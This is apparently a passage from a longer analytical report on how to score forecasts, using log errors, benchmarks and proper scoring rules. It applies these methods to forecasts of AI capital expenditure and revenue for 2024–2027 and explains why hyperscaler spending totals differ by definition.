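| Outcome for year 2 | 240 | 60 |

The basic measure is the log error:

log error = ln(outcome ÷ forecast)

The log error is ln(240 ÷ 200) = +0.18 for capex and ln(60 ÷ 50) = +0.18 for revenue, where ln is the natural logarithm. A positive error means the forecast was too low. Small log errors are close to ordinary percentages (an outcome 5% above the forecast gives +0.049), and a log error of ±0.69 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of two.

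Most businesses instead use the percentage error, which divides the difference between the forecast and the outcome by the outcome. A forecast of 100 has a percentage error of 50% if the outcome is 200 and 100% if the outcome is 50. The forecast is wrong by a factor of two in both cases, so the log errors, +0.69 and −0.69, are the same size.

This asymmetry gives forecasters a reason to aim low. Suppose an analyst thinks revenue is equally likely to be $50 billion, $100 billion or $200 billion. A forecast of $100 billion has an expected percentage error of 50%, but a forecast of $50 billion has one of only 42%, so an analyst judged by percentage error does best by forecasting the lowest figure. Under log error, the $100 billion forecast does better, with an expected absolute error of 0.46 against 0.69 for the $50 billion forecast. Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction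 accuracy for model selection and model estimation*, explains why choosing between forecasting methods by average percentage error systematically selects methods that predict too little, and recommends the log ratio. Dividing the error by the forecast instead of the outcome does not solve the problem. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* tested such relative errors on analysts' share price forecasts and found that they favoured the higher estimates.

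Another common fix is the "symmetric" percentage error, which divides the miss by the average of forecast and outcome. It treats a doubling and a halving alike. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) objects that it is not really symmetric, which is true for misses of equal size in dollars. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 50 gets an error of 67% and a forecast of 150 gets 40%. But log error has the same property (0.69 against 0.41), as must any measure that treats equal ratios alike. The better reason to prefer logs is that successive log changes can be added. Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1980), in *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?*, showed that the log ratio is the only measure of relative change that has this property, is symmetric, and matches ordinary percentages for small changes. Two successive rises of 5% make a rise of 10.25% in ordinary percentages, whereas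 two log changes of 0.049 make exactly 0.098.

A drawback of log scoring is that it discards the dollar size of the errors. The analyst missed capex by $40 billion and revenue by $10 billion, and a lender would care about the difference. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, found a related effect when they rescored European COVID-19 forecasts on a log scale. The ranking of the forecasting models changed, and the new scores penalized missing the start of an upswing more heavily and failing to foresee the fall after a peak less heavily.

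That would matter if AI spending fell. A forecast of $1,000 billion has a log error of −0.51 if the outcome is $600 billion. That error is smaller in size than the +0.69 for a forecast that a young lab would earn $5 billion when it earned $10 billion. Bosse and colleagues recommend log scores as a complement to ordinary ones. It seems right to do the same here, using log error to judge forecasting skill and reporting the miss in dollars beside it for anyone who has to plan around the forecast.

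### Bias

A single error cannot show a habit. Over several forecasts, the average of the log errors with their signs left in measures bias, and the average of their sizes measures accuracy. Suppose an analyst's errors over four years are:

| | Year A | Year B | Year C | Year D | Average | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | +0.10 | +0.24 | +0.18 | +0.20 | +0.18 | 0.18 |
| AI revenue | +0.30 | −0.25 | +0.20 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

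The capex forecasts are consistently too low, by about 20%. A reader who trusted the pattern could multiply the next forecast by 1.2. The revenue forecasts show no bias but are less accurate, and no fixed correction would improve them. Averaging the two rows would give a mild bias of +0.09, which doesn't accurately describe either set of forecasts.

### A wrong starting figure or a wrong growth rate

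In the running example both log errors are +0.18, but the analyst made a different mistake each time. Because logs add up, the error splits exactly into two parts:

log error = ln(true starting figure ÷ assumed starting figure) + ln(true growth factor ÷ forecast growth factor)

The capex analyst started from the correct figure of $150 billion but expected spending to grow by a factor of 1.33, and it grew by 1.6. The whole +0.18 is therefore a growth error. The revenue analyst correctly expected the lab's revenue to double, but started from $25 billion, and revenue actually went from $30 billion to $60 billion. That whole +0.18 comes from the starting figure. The capex analyst needs a better view of how fast companies will build, while the revenue analyst mainly needs better data about last year.

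The two parts of the error can also cancel. Suppose a forecaster takes a lab's December run rate of $12 billion as its revenue for the year, expects revenue to double, and forecasts $24 billion for the next year. The lab actually recognised $8 billion in the first year and tripled it in the second, also reaching $24 billion. The log error is zero because the starting error of −0.41 and the growth error of +0.41 cancel, which may not happen again the following year.

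Bosse and colleagues show that when a forecast starts from the right figure, its log error equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the time elapsed. The analyst underestimated capex growth by 0.18 a year. The same yearly error over three years would produce a log error of 0.55, and the outcome would be 73% above the forecast. An analyst can therefore make a large error in a long-range forecast without being unusually incompetent.

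### Months early or late

A forecast of a growing quantity can be right about the level and wrong about when it arrives. Rearranging the relation above turns a log error into time:

months early = log error ÷ monthly log growth

A negative result means the outcome is late. In the example, capex grew from $150 billion to $240 billion, a log growth of 0.47 over the year, or 0.039 a month. Dividing the log error of 0.18 by 0.039 shows that yearly spending reached the forecast level about 4.7 months early. The lab's revenue doubled, a log growth of 0.058 a month, so the same log error comes to 3.2 months.

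Suppose instead that the lab's revenue had risen only to $42 billion. The log error would be −0.17 and the monthly growth 0.028, so revenue would reach the forecast level about six months late if that growth continued. Anyone with quarterly figures can check the date of an early outcome directly, but the estimate for a late one depends on growth that has not happened yet.

Expressing the error in months is useful for capex, because construction delays and electricity suppliers' plans are also measured in months. The measure is less useful when growth is slow. At 2% a year, the same error of −0.17 would mean that the quantity reaches the forecast almost nine years late. At zero growth, the calculation would require dividing by zero, so the scorer should record that the quantity may never reach the forecast.

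### Compared with a simple benchmark

Some quantities are harder to forecast than others, so an error of 0.18 might be poor in one case and excellent in another. A simple benchmark gives a rough idea of the difficulty. The one used here assumes that last year's growth will repeat, based only on the figures the analyst had in December.

| | Capex | AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's growth factor | 1.5 | 5 |
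| Benchmark forecast | 225 | 125 |
| Benchmark's log error | +0.06 | −0.73 |
| Analyst's log error | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| Analyst's error ÷ benchmark's error, in size | 2.8 | 0.25 |

The analyst's capex forecast was less accurate than extrapolating last year's growth would have been. The revenue forecast was four times as accurate as extrapolation, because the analyst saw that revenue would not rise fivefold again. The raw log errors did not show this difference.

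Giving the benchmark the corrected year 1 revenue of $30 billion would be unfair. The benchmark would then have forecast $180 billion, with an error of −1.10, and the analyst would have looked even better by comparison.

With several years of forecasts, the usual method is to divide the average size of the forecaster's errors by the average size of the benchmark's. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) lists this ratio alongside alternatives that divide each error separately and average afterwards. Averaging first is safer here because the benchmark will sometimes nearly match the outcome by luck, and that year's ratio would dominate the average.

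A useful second benchmark for capex is the midpoint of the companies' own guidance on the forecast date, because a forecaster may beat the benchmark based on last year's growth merely by repeating what the companies have announced.

### Ranges and probabilities

A careful forecaster gives a range as well as a single figure. An 80% range should contain the outcome about eight times in ten, and the share of outcomes that fall inside the ranges is called coverage. Coverage is easy to calculate, but it is also easy to game. A forecaster who gives an absurdly wide range eight times and an impossible one twice will achieve exactly 80% coverage without providing any useful information.

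Forecast ranges that contain the same share of outcomes can differ in quality. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, simulated 100,000 forecasts by each of three methods. The 95% ranges from all three contained almost exactly 95% of outcomes. The method with the narrowest ranges on average was not the best, because its ranges shrank to a point when uncertainty was greatest. A useful score therefore has to combine width and misses.

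Pinball loss does this. The forecaster states, say, three figures: a low one that the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below, a middle one with a 50% chance, and a high one with a 90% chance. Each figure then receives a penalty:

- if the outcome is above the figure, the penalty is the stated chance × the size of the log error
- if the outcome is below the figure, the penalty is (1 − the stated chance) × the size of the log error

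The score is the average penalty, and lower is better. Suppose three forecasters all give $50 billion as their middle figure for the lab's revenue, and the outcome is $60 billion.

| Forecaster | Low, middle and high figures | Penalties | Score | Outcome inside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 30, 50, 80 | 0.069, 0.091, 0.029 | 0.063 | Yes |
| Overconfident | 48, 50, 52 | 0.022, 0.091, 0.129 | 0.081 | No |
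| Vague | 5, 50, 500 | 0.248, 0.091, 0.212 | 0.184 | Yes |

Coverage alone would rate the moderate and vague forecasters equally. Pinball loss puts the vague one last, behind even the forecaster whose range missed.

Because the weights are uneven, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the outcome has a 90% chance of falling below the high figure and a 10% chance of exceeding it. Raising the figure slightly would add to the penalty at a rate of 0.1 if the outcome is lower, and reduce it at a rate of 0.9 if the outcome is higher. The expected increase (0.9 × 0.1) equals the expected reduction (0.1 × 0.9), so the forecaster gains nothing by moving the figure in either direction.

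Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea back at least to a 1952 paper by Good. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that capex will exceed $200 billion. An intuitive rule penalises the distance between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while stating 100% gives 0.3. The forecaster therefore does better by claiming certainty, and readers can no longer tell a 60% belief from a 95% one. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) uses this absolute score as its example of an improper rule. Squaring the distance makes the rule proper, with an expected penalty of 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. This squared version is the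 Brier score, proposed by Brier in 1950.

Improper rules also mislead forecasters who are trying to be honest. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 records of air pressure forecasts, each with an estimated spread, and used several scoring rules to choose a factor for multiplying the spread. The actual errors were about 1.55 times the stated spread. Four proper rules gave factors between 1.62 and 2.41. Two improper rules gave 0.05 and 0.02, which would make the forecasts look nearly certain. Both rules sound reasonable, and meteorologists had used one of them in practice.

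A test involving the quarterly sales of Amazon's cloud business, a figure closely related to AI revenue, had a similar flaw. Jiang and colleagues at first gave separate credit for a range that contained the outcome and for a range that was narrow. One of Alibaba's Qwen models forecast $37.0 billion to $39.6 billion. Actual sales were $42.2 billion, but the forecast still earned 15.8 points out of 100 for being narrow. They replaced the rule with a proper scoring rule for 80% ranges, which penalises a forecast by the width of its range plus ten times the distance of any miss. The model's next attempt also missed and earned no credit for its range.

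A forecaster who can supply a full set of probabilities, and not just three figures, can use the continuous ranked probability score, which Gneiting and Raftery credit to Matheson and Winkler (1976). Imagine asking for the probability that revenue will be at most $1 billion, at most $2 billion and so on, and scoring every answer with the Brier score. Added up over ever finer steps, those scores give:

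CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ outcome})² dx

F(x) is the stated probability that the outcome will be x or less, and the second term is 1 when x is at or above the actual outcome and 0 otherwise. The score equals twice the average pinball loss over all probability levels. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) describes how the American COVID-19 Forecast Hub approximated it from 23 figures per forecast. For a single-number forecast, the score is the size of the error, so forecasters with and without ranges can be compared on one scale. The score remains proper when applied to the logarithms of the forecast and outcome.

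The logarithmic score is a respectable alternative that depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare it with the distance-based score on an invented epidemic with 190 cases, far more than either of two forecasts suggested. The lower, more spread-out forecast did better on the logarithmic score because it had given 190 slightly more probability, while the higher one did better on the distance-based score because its figures were closer. Somebody preparing for a bad case would have had 128 hospital beds ready under the higher forecast and 118 under the lower. People who build power lines or lend to data centres are in much the same position, which is a good reason to use a score that counts closeness.

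### Ten forecasts and one outcome

Suppose ten analysts forecast next year's capex and all ten are too low, by 0.25 on average. One unexpected chip order could have raised spending and caused all ten errors, so they are weaker evidence that analysts are too cautious than ten independent errors would be. If the analysts' errors have a correlation of r with one another, the ten forecasts carry as much information about bias as 10 ÷ (1 + 9r) independent ones, or about 1.2 when r is 0.8.

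Ten forecasts of the same outcome can at least be ranked, since a shock that hits everyone does not favour anyone in particular. The ranking may still be a poor measure of skill. In a year when every forecast was too low, the highest one ranks first, and someone who always forecasts high would have won without any insight into that year.

Timing can distort comparisons even more. By the last weeks of a year, the companies have reported three quarters of their capex and given guidance for the fourth, so an analyst can be almost exactly right by copying those figures. A forecast published in November will therefore nearly always be more accurate than one published the previous January. Even at mid-year, including spending that is already known makes the error look smaller. Suppose capex was $100 billion in the first half, and the analyst expects $120 billion in the second half but the companies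 spend $140 billion. The log error is 0.09 for the full year and 0.15 for the second half alone.

Forecasts should be scored at fixed lead times, for example 24, 12 and 6 months before the end of the period, using the forecast each person had in effect on that day. Bracher and colleagues recommend inspecting scores separately by lead time because long-range errors vary more and can dominate an average. Scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced exactly the same set of situations (Gneiting and Raftery), so a forecaster who skips the difficult years should not get credit for a good average.

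The choice of which forecasts to score can also introduce error. People remember the commentator who predicted the boom and the one who was badly wrong, and forecasters reprint their successes. If 20 commentators each have a one in ten chance of landing within 5% of the outcome by luck, the chance that at least one of them does so is 88%. A fair sample starts from a list of forecasters and dates drawn up without looking at the outcomes, and it includes forgotten forecasts.

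### Skill or luck

The standard tool for deciding whether one forecaster is really better than another is the Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012), its co-author describes the question as whether the apparent winner is "truly superior or merely lucky". For each period, the test takes the difference between the two forecasters' penalties, and then calculates:

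DM = average difference ÷ standard error of that average

The standard error measures how much the average would vary by chance. With many periods, an average more than about two standard errors from zero is unlikely if the two forecasters are equally good.

The revenue errors in the bias example had sizes of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.25. If a benchmark's errors were 0.50, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.30, the forecaster was better by 0.20, −0.05, 0.20 and 0.05, or 0.10 on average. The standard error is 0.06 and the test result is 1.6. The forecaster's errors were 29% smaller on average, but luck could reasonably explain the difference. With the same average and spread over sixteen years, the test result would be 3.3, and the difference would be hard to attribute to luck.

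The current AI boom has produced only three complete years of outcomes, 2023 to 2025, with a fourth almost finished, which is far short of sixteen. A forecaster would have a one in sixteen chance of beating an equally good rival in all four years by luck alone. The test's ±2 threshold is an approximation for long records, and four periods would need a much stricter one.

Using quarters instead of years provides more data points, but much of their information overlaps. Two twelve-month forecasts made a quarter apart share nine months, and a single surprise can spoil four forecasts in a row. The test can allow for this overlap, but estimating it also takes data. Pooling several companies is also difficult because, as Bracher and colleagues note, the test has no widely accepted extension for forecasts of several related series. The test also assumes that the average gap between the forecasters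 stays stable over time. Diebold considers this a workable approximation in many settings and advises checking it against the record. There is little reason to take it for granted in a market where revenue may grow fivefold one year and double the next, and the record is too short to check it.

The same shortage of outcomes makes ranges hard to test. A forecaster with well-calibrated 80% ranges will miss two or more outcomes out of four 18% of the time.

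A short record can still answer some questions. A single year's outcome that falls well outside a forecaster's 98% range casts serious doubt on that person's sense of certainty. The difference between errors of 0.05 and 1.0 at the same lead time also matters to anyone who relied on the forecasts, whatever caused it. But the AI record is still too short to rank forecasters whose errors differ by a few hundredths.

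### A score sheet

On the forecast date, the forecaster or scorekeeper fills in the columns up to the benchmark forecast. They fill in the rest when the named source publishes the outcome. Each lead time gets its own sheet. The capex and revenue rows have no combined total, because a good capex forecast could then hide a poor revenue forecast, and scoring the two jointly needs a different method.

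| | Companies and exact quantity | Period | Source of outcome and rule for revisions | Forecast date and lead time | Assumed starting figure | Forecast (low, middle, high) | Benchmark forecast | Outcome | Log error | Part from starting figure | Part from growth | Months early (+) or late (−) | Benchmark's log error | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capex** | | | | | | | | | | | | | | |
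| **AI revenue** | | | | | | | | | | | | | | |

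## How is AI capital expenditure counted, and how accurate have forecasts of it been?

Testing a capex forecast requires an actual figure to compare it with, and published totals for the same year can differ by more than $100 billion. For 2025, Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* puts the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $416 billion. Buckley's *Hyperscaler data center capex jumped 57% in 2025 as AI deployments accelerated* reports a total of just over $340 billion from the market research firm Dell'Oro Group, which counts only the same four companies' spending on data centres. Epoch AI's total, which also includes Oracle, is nearly $500 billion. Each total may be right for what it measures, but a forecast has to be compared with the total its author meant to predict.

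### Why the totals differ

The choice of companies makes the most visible difference to the total. Platformonomics counts only four, because no other company comes close to their spending, and complains that others apply the word "hyperscaler" to as many as 21 companies. Synergy Research Group has the longest list, and its *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) gives $127 billion in capital expenditure for the second quarter of 2025. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) gives $106 billion for a shorter list one quarter later.

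A capital expenditure total that covers more companies is not always larger. TrendForce, a research firm that follows the memory and server markets, adds ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to the five American hyperscalers. The growth rates in Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026), which reports TrendForce's figures, imply about $465 billion for all nine companies in 2025 and roughly $415 billion for the American five. Platformonomics reached roughly $415 billion with only four companies, so TrendForce must be leaving out something that Platformonomics counts, probably finance leases.

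A finance lease works much like a purchase on credit. The company uses a server for most of its life and pays in instalments, so it pays little cash in the year the server arrives. About $29 billion of Microsoft's $118 billion of capex in 2025 came from finance leases, and a count of cash purchases misses all of it. But including leases can double-count chips that an outside firm buys and leases to Microsoft, because the chips can appear in both companies' capex. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) therefore leaves finance leases out of its worldwide estimate where it can.

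Both methods miss some data centre construction. Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly update by Fitzgerald (2026), who writes Platformonomics. Other investors pay most of the construction cost, and Meta will pay to lease the sites from 2028 and 2029.

Financial years also differ between companies, with Microsoft's ending in June and Oracle's in May. When spending grows by 70% a year, the total for a twelve-month period is about 23% lower if the period starts six months earlier.

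Separating out the AI part is harder still, because the companies do not publish it. Amazon comes closest by reporting capex for its cloud division, which was $96.5 billion of the company's $134.7 billion in 2025. Much of the rest went on warehouses, trucks and satellites. Even this leaves the amount unclear, since Buckley gives Dell'Oro's figure for Amazon's data centres as $125 billion. Alphabet uses its servers for search and YouTube as well as for AI, so outsiders cannot assign its spending to one business. Epoch AI has looked for clues in the types of assets companies own, but only Microsoft and Meta report these every quarter.

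Goldman Sachs counts all hyperscaler capex above the 2022 level as AI capex. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $159 billion for 2022, so a 2026 total of $794 billion would include about $635 billion for AI. This shortcut assumes that without AI the companies would still be spending what they spent in 2022, which nobody can check.

Hyperscaler totals also leave out other builders. Klein omits Anthropic and OpenAI because they do not yet have comparable audited figures. Dell'Oro now has a separate category for AI labs and neoclouds, and expects it to grow by nearly 60% a year, faster than any other customer group.

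### Epoch AI's series

Adding up the capex figures companies announce on earnings calls mixes several definitions. As Epoch AI explains, Microsoft includes new finance leases and equipment it has received but not yet paid for. Meta includes its repayments on existing finance leases instead of the value of new ones. Alphabet and Oracle report only cash purchases.

Epoch AI works from the companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in which each figure has a standard machine-readable label. For each quarter, it adds the cash paid for property and equipment to the value of assets obtained through new finance leases. If a company does not use the lease label, Epoch AI estimates the lease figure. For Meta, it uses the change in the value of leased assets on the books.

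When a filing gives only a total for the year so far, Epoch AI subtracts the previous total to find the latest quarter. Microsoft's fiscal quarters match calendar quarters, but Oracle's do not, so Epoch AI assigns each Oracle quarter to the calendar quarter it overlaps most. For example, Oracle's September to November 2025 quarter counts as the fourth quarter of 2025.

The series' lease estimates may be too low, and Epoch AI excludes operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rental. The series also includes spending on Amazon's warehouses. But Epoch AI applies nearly the same rule to all five companies in every quarter, and testing a forecast requires that consistency.

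Epoch AI keeps a second series without the leases for comparison with the companies' cash income. Poleg publishes a similar cash-only series for the same companies, and adds a quarter only after all five have reported it, because a partial total would look like a fall in spending. Epoch AI's broader series grew by 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, and the cash series by about 70% a year up to early 2026. The definition changes the level of spending a good deal but the growth rate very little, so growth forecasts are easier to score fairly than dollar forecasts.

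### One forecast under six definitions

Epoch AI projects $770 billion for 2026, but such totals depend heavily on how capital expenditure is defined. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, gives two totals for the same five companies. Their cash purchases should exceed $690 billion in their 2026 financial years, while their guidance for calendar 2026 comes to nearly $800 billion, including finance leases and customers' prepayments. The table compares Epoch AI's projection with these and other estimates for 2026, in billions of dollars. The nine-company figure comes from Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, which reports TrendForce's October forecast.

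| Quantity for 2026 | Estimate | Log error of the $770 billion projection |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers, cash purchases, financial years (FactSet) | 690 | −0.11 |
| Five hyperscalers, calendar year, with finance leases (FactSet) | 800 | +0.04 |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, October guidance (Fitzgerald) | 730 | −0.05 |
| Nine American and Chinese companies (Telecompaper) | 957 | +0.22 |
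| AI investment in the United States (Goldman Sachs) | 581 | −0.28 |
| AI investment worldwide (Goldman Sachs) | 1,000 | +0.26 |

If a 5% margin is allowed, the projection is correct only on the second row. That row is the fair comparison because Epoch AI was projecting calendar-year spending by those five companies, including new finance leases. Even this comparison is inexact, because FactSet's figure includes prepayments.

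### Forecasts for 2024 and 2025

An early forecast, made in September 2024, put capital expenditure for 2025 at $253 billion. Kindig (2026), in *AI Capex to Hit $1 Trillion*, attributes it to Goldman Sachs, but the chart behind the figure credits both Goldman Sachs and FactSet, and shows analysts repeatedly raising their estimates. The $253 billion is therefore probably a consensus forecast that Goldman Sachs compiled rather than its own.

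Three other forecasts can be dated to within a few weeks. *Technology in 2025* (Dane, 2025) cites estimates from May and December 2024. Investing.com's *Hyperscalers' massive 2025 capex hike for AI means big wins for NVIDIA* reports Morgan Stanley's forecast after the companies' third-quarter 2024 results. The table uses Platformonomics' totals for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft as the outcomes, in billions of dollars. Lead times are approximate and run to the end of the forecast year.

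| Forecast made | Source | Year | Lead time in months | Forecast | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Estimate cited by Dane | 2024 | 7 | 188 | 251 | +0.29 |
| September 2024 | Consensus, from Kindig | 2025 | 15 | 253 | 416 | +0.50 |
| November 2024 | Morgan Stanley, from Investing.com | 2025 | 14 | over 300 | 416 | at most +0.33 |
| December 2024 | Estimate cited by Dane | 2025 | 13 | over 250 | 416 | at most +0.51 |
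| Early 2025 | Consensus, from Kindig | 2025 | 11 | 280 | 416 | +0.40 |
| Mid-2025 | Consensus, from Kindig | 2025 | 6 | 308 to 325 | 416 | +0.27 |
| November 2025 | Consensus, from Kindig | 2025 | 1 | 394 | 416 | +0.05 |

Every forecast was too low. The four companies spent $251 billion in 2024, so the September 2024 consensus for 2025 turned out to allow for almost no growth. The analysts may have left out leases, which could explain some of the shortfall. The choice of outcome figure matters less, since Kindig's $410 billion for 2025 would lower that year's errors by only 0.01.

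The result also can't be explained by a forecast miss at just one company. Morgan Stanley's forecasts of $96.4 billion for Amazon and $89.9 billion for Microsoft were too low by 0.33 and 0.27, respectively.

The table covers only two outcomes, and six of its seven rows share one of them. It also draws heavily on an article by Kindig, who argues that analysts underestimate AI spending and whose firm owns shares in Nvidia and the memory maker Micron. But Goldman Sachs supports the general pattern, finding that the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of roughly 20%, while actual growth exceeded 50% in both years.

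### Forecasts for 2026, a year still in progress

The companies' latest guidance is the best available substitute for the 2026 outcome. Fitzgerald puts the combined October figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. The errors below use the midpoint, $730 billion, and are provisional.

Late in 2025, Barton wrote in *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle* that the consensus for 2026 was $518 billion, 65% higher than at the start of 2025, which implies an earlier consensus of about $314 billion. Finviz's *AI Overdrive* reports a consensus of $667 billion early in 2026, after a rise of $127 billion during the earnings season, so it was $540 billion when the season began.

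| Forecast made | Source | Lead time in months | Forecast, $ billion | Provisional log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Consensus, from Kindig | 27 | 284 | +0.94 |
| Start of 2025 | Consensus, from Barton | 24 | 314 | +0.84 |
| October 2025 | Consensus, from Goldman Sachs | 14 | 465 | +0.45 |
| November 2025 | Consensus, from Goldman Sachs | 13 | 527 | +0.33 |
| January 2026 | Consensus, from Finviz | 11 | 540 | +0.30 |
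| Early 2026 | Company guidance, from Fitzgerald | 11 | over 640 | at most +0.13 |
| Early 2026, after the guidance | Consensus, from Finviz | 10 | 667 | +0.09 |
| July 2026 | Company guidance, from Fitzgerald | 5 | 720 to 745 | 0.00 |

The consensus figures may cover a slightly different group of companies, because Goldman Sachs does not name the hyperscalers it includes. If Oracle is one of them, the right comparison is FactSet's figure of nearly $800 billion, and each consensus error would be larger by about 0.09.

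The final total could also change. The four companies had spent more than $515 billion through September. To reach its guidance, Alphabet has to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter, up from $51 billion in the third. Meta has to spend at least $49 billion, up from $35 billion. Amazon and Microsoft together would have to spend less than they did in the third quarter to stay within their guidance, partly because Amazon's guidance covers cash purchases, while Fitzgerald also counts its finance leases. If Amazon and Microsoft repeat their third-quarter spending and Alphabet and Meta reach the middle of their ranges, the total will be about $760 billion, and every error in the table will rise by 0.04.

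### Dell'Oro's and TrendForce's revisions

Dell'Oro forecasts data centre capex for the whole world, including spending by telecoms companies and ordinary businesses. Spending reached $455 billion in 2024, and in March 2025 the firm expected it to grow another 30% that year, according to CIO Dive. It grew 57%, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Capex Surges 57 Percent in 2025 as AI Deployments Accelerate* (2026). The log error was +0.19, smaller than most of those for the four companies at a similar lead time.

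Dell'Oro Group's long-range forecasts changed much more. In February 2025, its *Data Center Capex to Surpass $1 Trillion by 2029* (2025) projected growth of 21% a year, which would bring spending from its 2024 total to about $670 billion in 2026. By March 2026, the firm expected spending to pass $1 trillion in 2026, three years earlier than it had first forecast. The new forecast for 2026 was at least about 50% above the old path (0.41 in natural logs), but the actual total for the year is not yet known.

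Dell'Oro Group's *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030* raises the firm's forecast again, to nearly double the one from about six months earlier. It cites higher guidance from the hyperscalers, more power capacity and higher commodity costs.

TrendForce revised its forecasts even faster. At the start of August 2026 it expected its nine companies to spend $887 billion in 2026 and about $1.3 trillion in 2027. By mid-October the figures were $957 billion and more than $1.5 trillion. About half of the increase for 2027, measured in logs, came from the higher starting figure for 2026, and the rest came from raising the growth forecast for 2027 from about 50% to 60%. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft hardly changed their guidance over those ten weeks. TrendForce may have been catching up with the figures those four companies published at the end of July,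 or it may have expected more from the other five.

### Analysts, company guidance and simple extrapolation

Comparing the consensus with a simple benchmark that repeats the previous year's growth rate is one way to check whether an error of +0.3 could have been avoided. The table below applies both growth rates to Vanguard's yearly totals. The consensus rates come from Goldman Sachs for 2024 and 2025 and from Finviz's figures for 2026. Vanguard does not name the companies included in its totals, and its 2026 figure must be partly an estimate.

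| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, provisional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex, $ billion | 241 | 416 | 777 |
| Growth that analysts expected at the start of the year | 20% | 20% | 31% |
| Analysts' log error | +0.27 | +0.36 | +0.35 |
| Previous year's growth | −3% | 56% | 73% |
| Log error from repeating it | +0.48 | +0.10 | +0.08 |

Analysts predicted 2024 spending better than the benchmark did. Spending had slipped in 2023, so the benchmark predicted another small fall, while analysts could see that the companies were ordering AI chips. Over the next two years, the benchmark's errors were less than a third of the analysts'. Epoch AI's $770 billion projection, with an error of about +0.04, used a similar method, extending a trend fitted to all the quarters since mid-2023. Epoch AI describes such trend lines as simple extrapolations, not its considered view of what will happen.

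The fairest test of guidance comes from Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which, unlike Microsoft, all gave a figure for calendar 2026 early in the year. According to Kindig, analysts had expected the three to spend $371 billion. The midpoints of the companies' guidance totaled $505 billion, and by October the companies had raised that total to $560 billion. Measured against the October figure, the analysts' error was +0.41 and the companies' was +0.10.

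The three companies' capex grew by 70% in 2025. Assuming another year of 70% growth would have given a forecast of $507 billion, close to what the companies then announced. Analysts raised their forecasts sharply within days of the announcements, so they seem to have been waiting for information they could have inferred from the trend.

Extrapolation was more accurate than guidance in only two of the three comparisons, both in the middle of a boom. It failed at the start of the boom and will fail again when growth slows sharply. Guidance should do better then, because the managers who cut a budget are the first to know about it.

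### Forecasts for 2027

Nobody can test the forecasts for 2027 yet. In August, Kindig reported a consensus of $934.5 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, 28% above the guidance for 2026 at the time. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely for the same four. Vanguard shows about $1.1 trillion for the companies it counts as hyperscalers, and Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* has a baseline of $1,011 billion for AI capex worldwide. TrendForce's forecast of $1.5 trillion covers nine companies, so it is not necessarily bolder than the others.

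If the four companies repeated this year's growth, they would spend about $1.28 trillion in 2027, well above the consensus. So far they have said only that spending will rise "significantly" (Alphabet) or be "meaningfully more" (Amazon). If spending stayed flat in 2027, the log error would be −0.56 for the benchmark and about −0.25 for the consensus. Analysts' caution would then seem much better justified than it does now.

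### Why the forecasts were too low

Analysts repeatedly assumed that growth in capital expenditure would soon return to normal. In December 2025, Goldman Sachs reported that analysts expected the hyperscalers' yearly growth to slow from 75% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% by the end of 2026. The next month, *The $600 billion wave of AI 'capex' growth boosting stocks* (Edwards, 2026) also reported warnings of a slowdown. But in the third quarter of 2026, Fitzgerald's four companies spent 84% more than a year earlier.

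The assumption was reasonable at first. Dell'Oro had measured only 4% growth in worldwide data centre capex for 2023, and Converge Digest's *Dell'Oro* (2024) reports that the firm then forecast 17% growth for the largest cloud companies in 2024. Dell'Oro kept making the assumption after two years of growth above 50% had made it harder to defend. In August 2025 the firm allowed for a possible slowdown in 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *DC capex to rise 21% annually through 2029*. Dell'Oro's January 2026 forecast for 2030 implies growth of only about 16% a year.

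This kind of error compounds over two years. The September 2024 consensus for 2026 was too low by 0.94. About half of that came from underestimating 2025, and the rest from expecting 12% growth in 2026, when the companies now plan about 75%. This explanation fits all three years and seems to me the strongest of the four that people usually offer.

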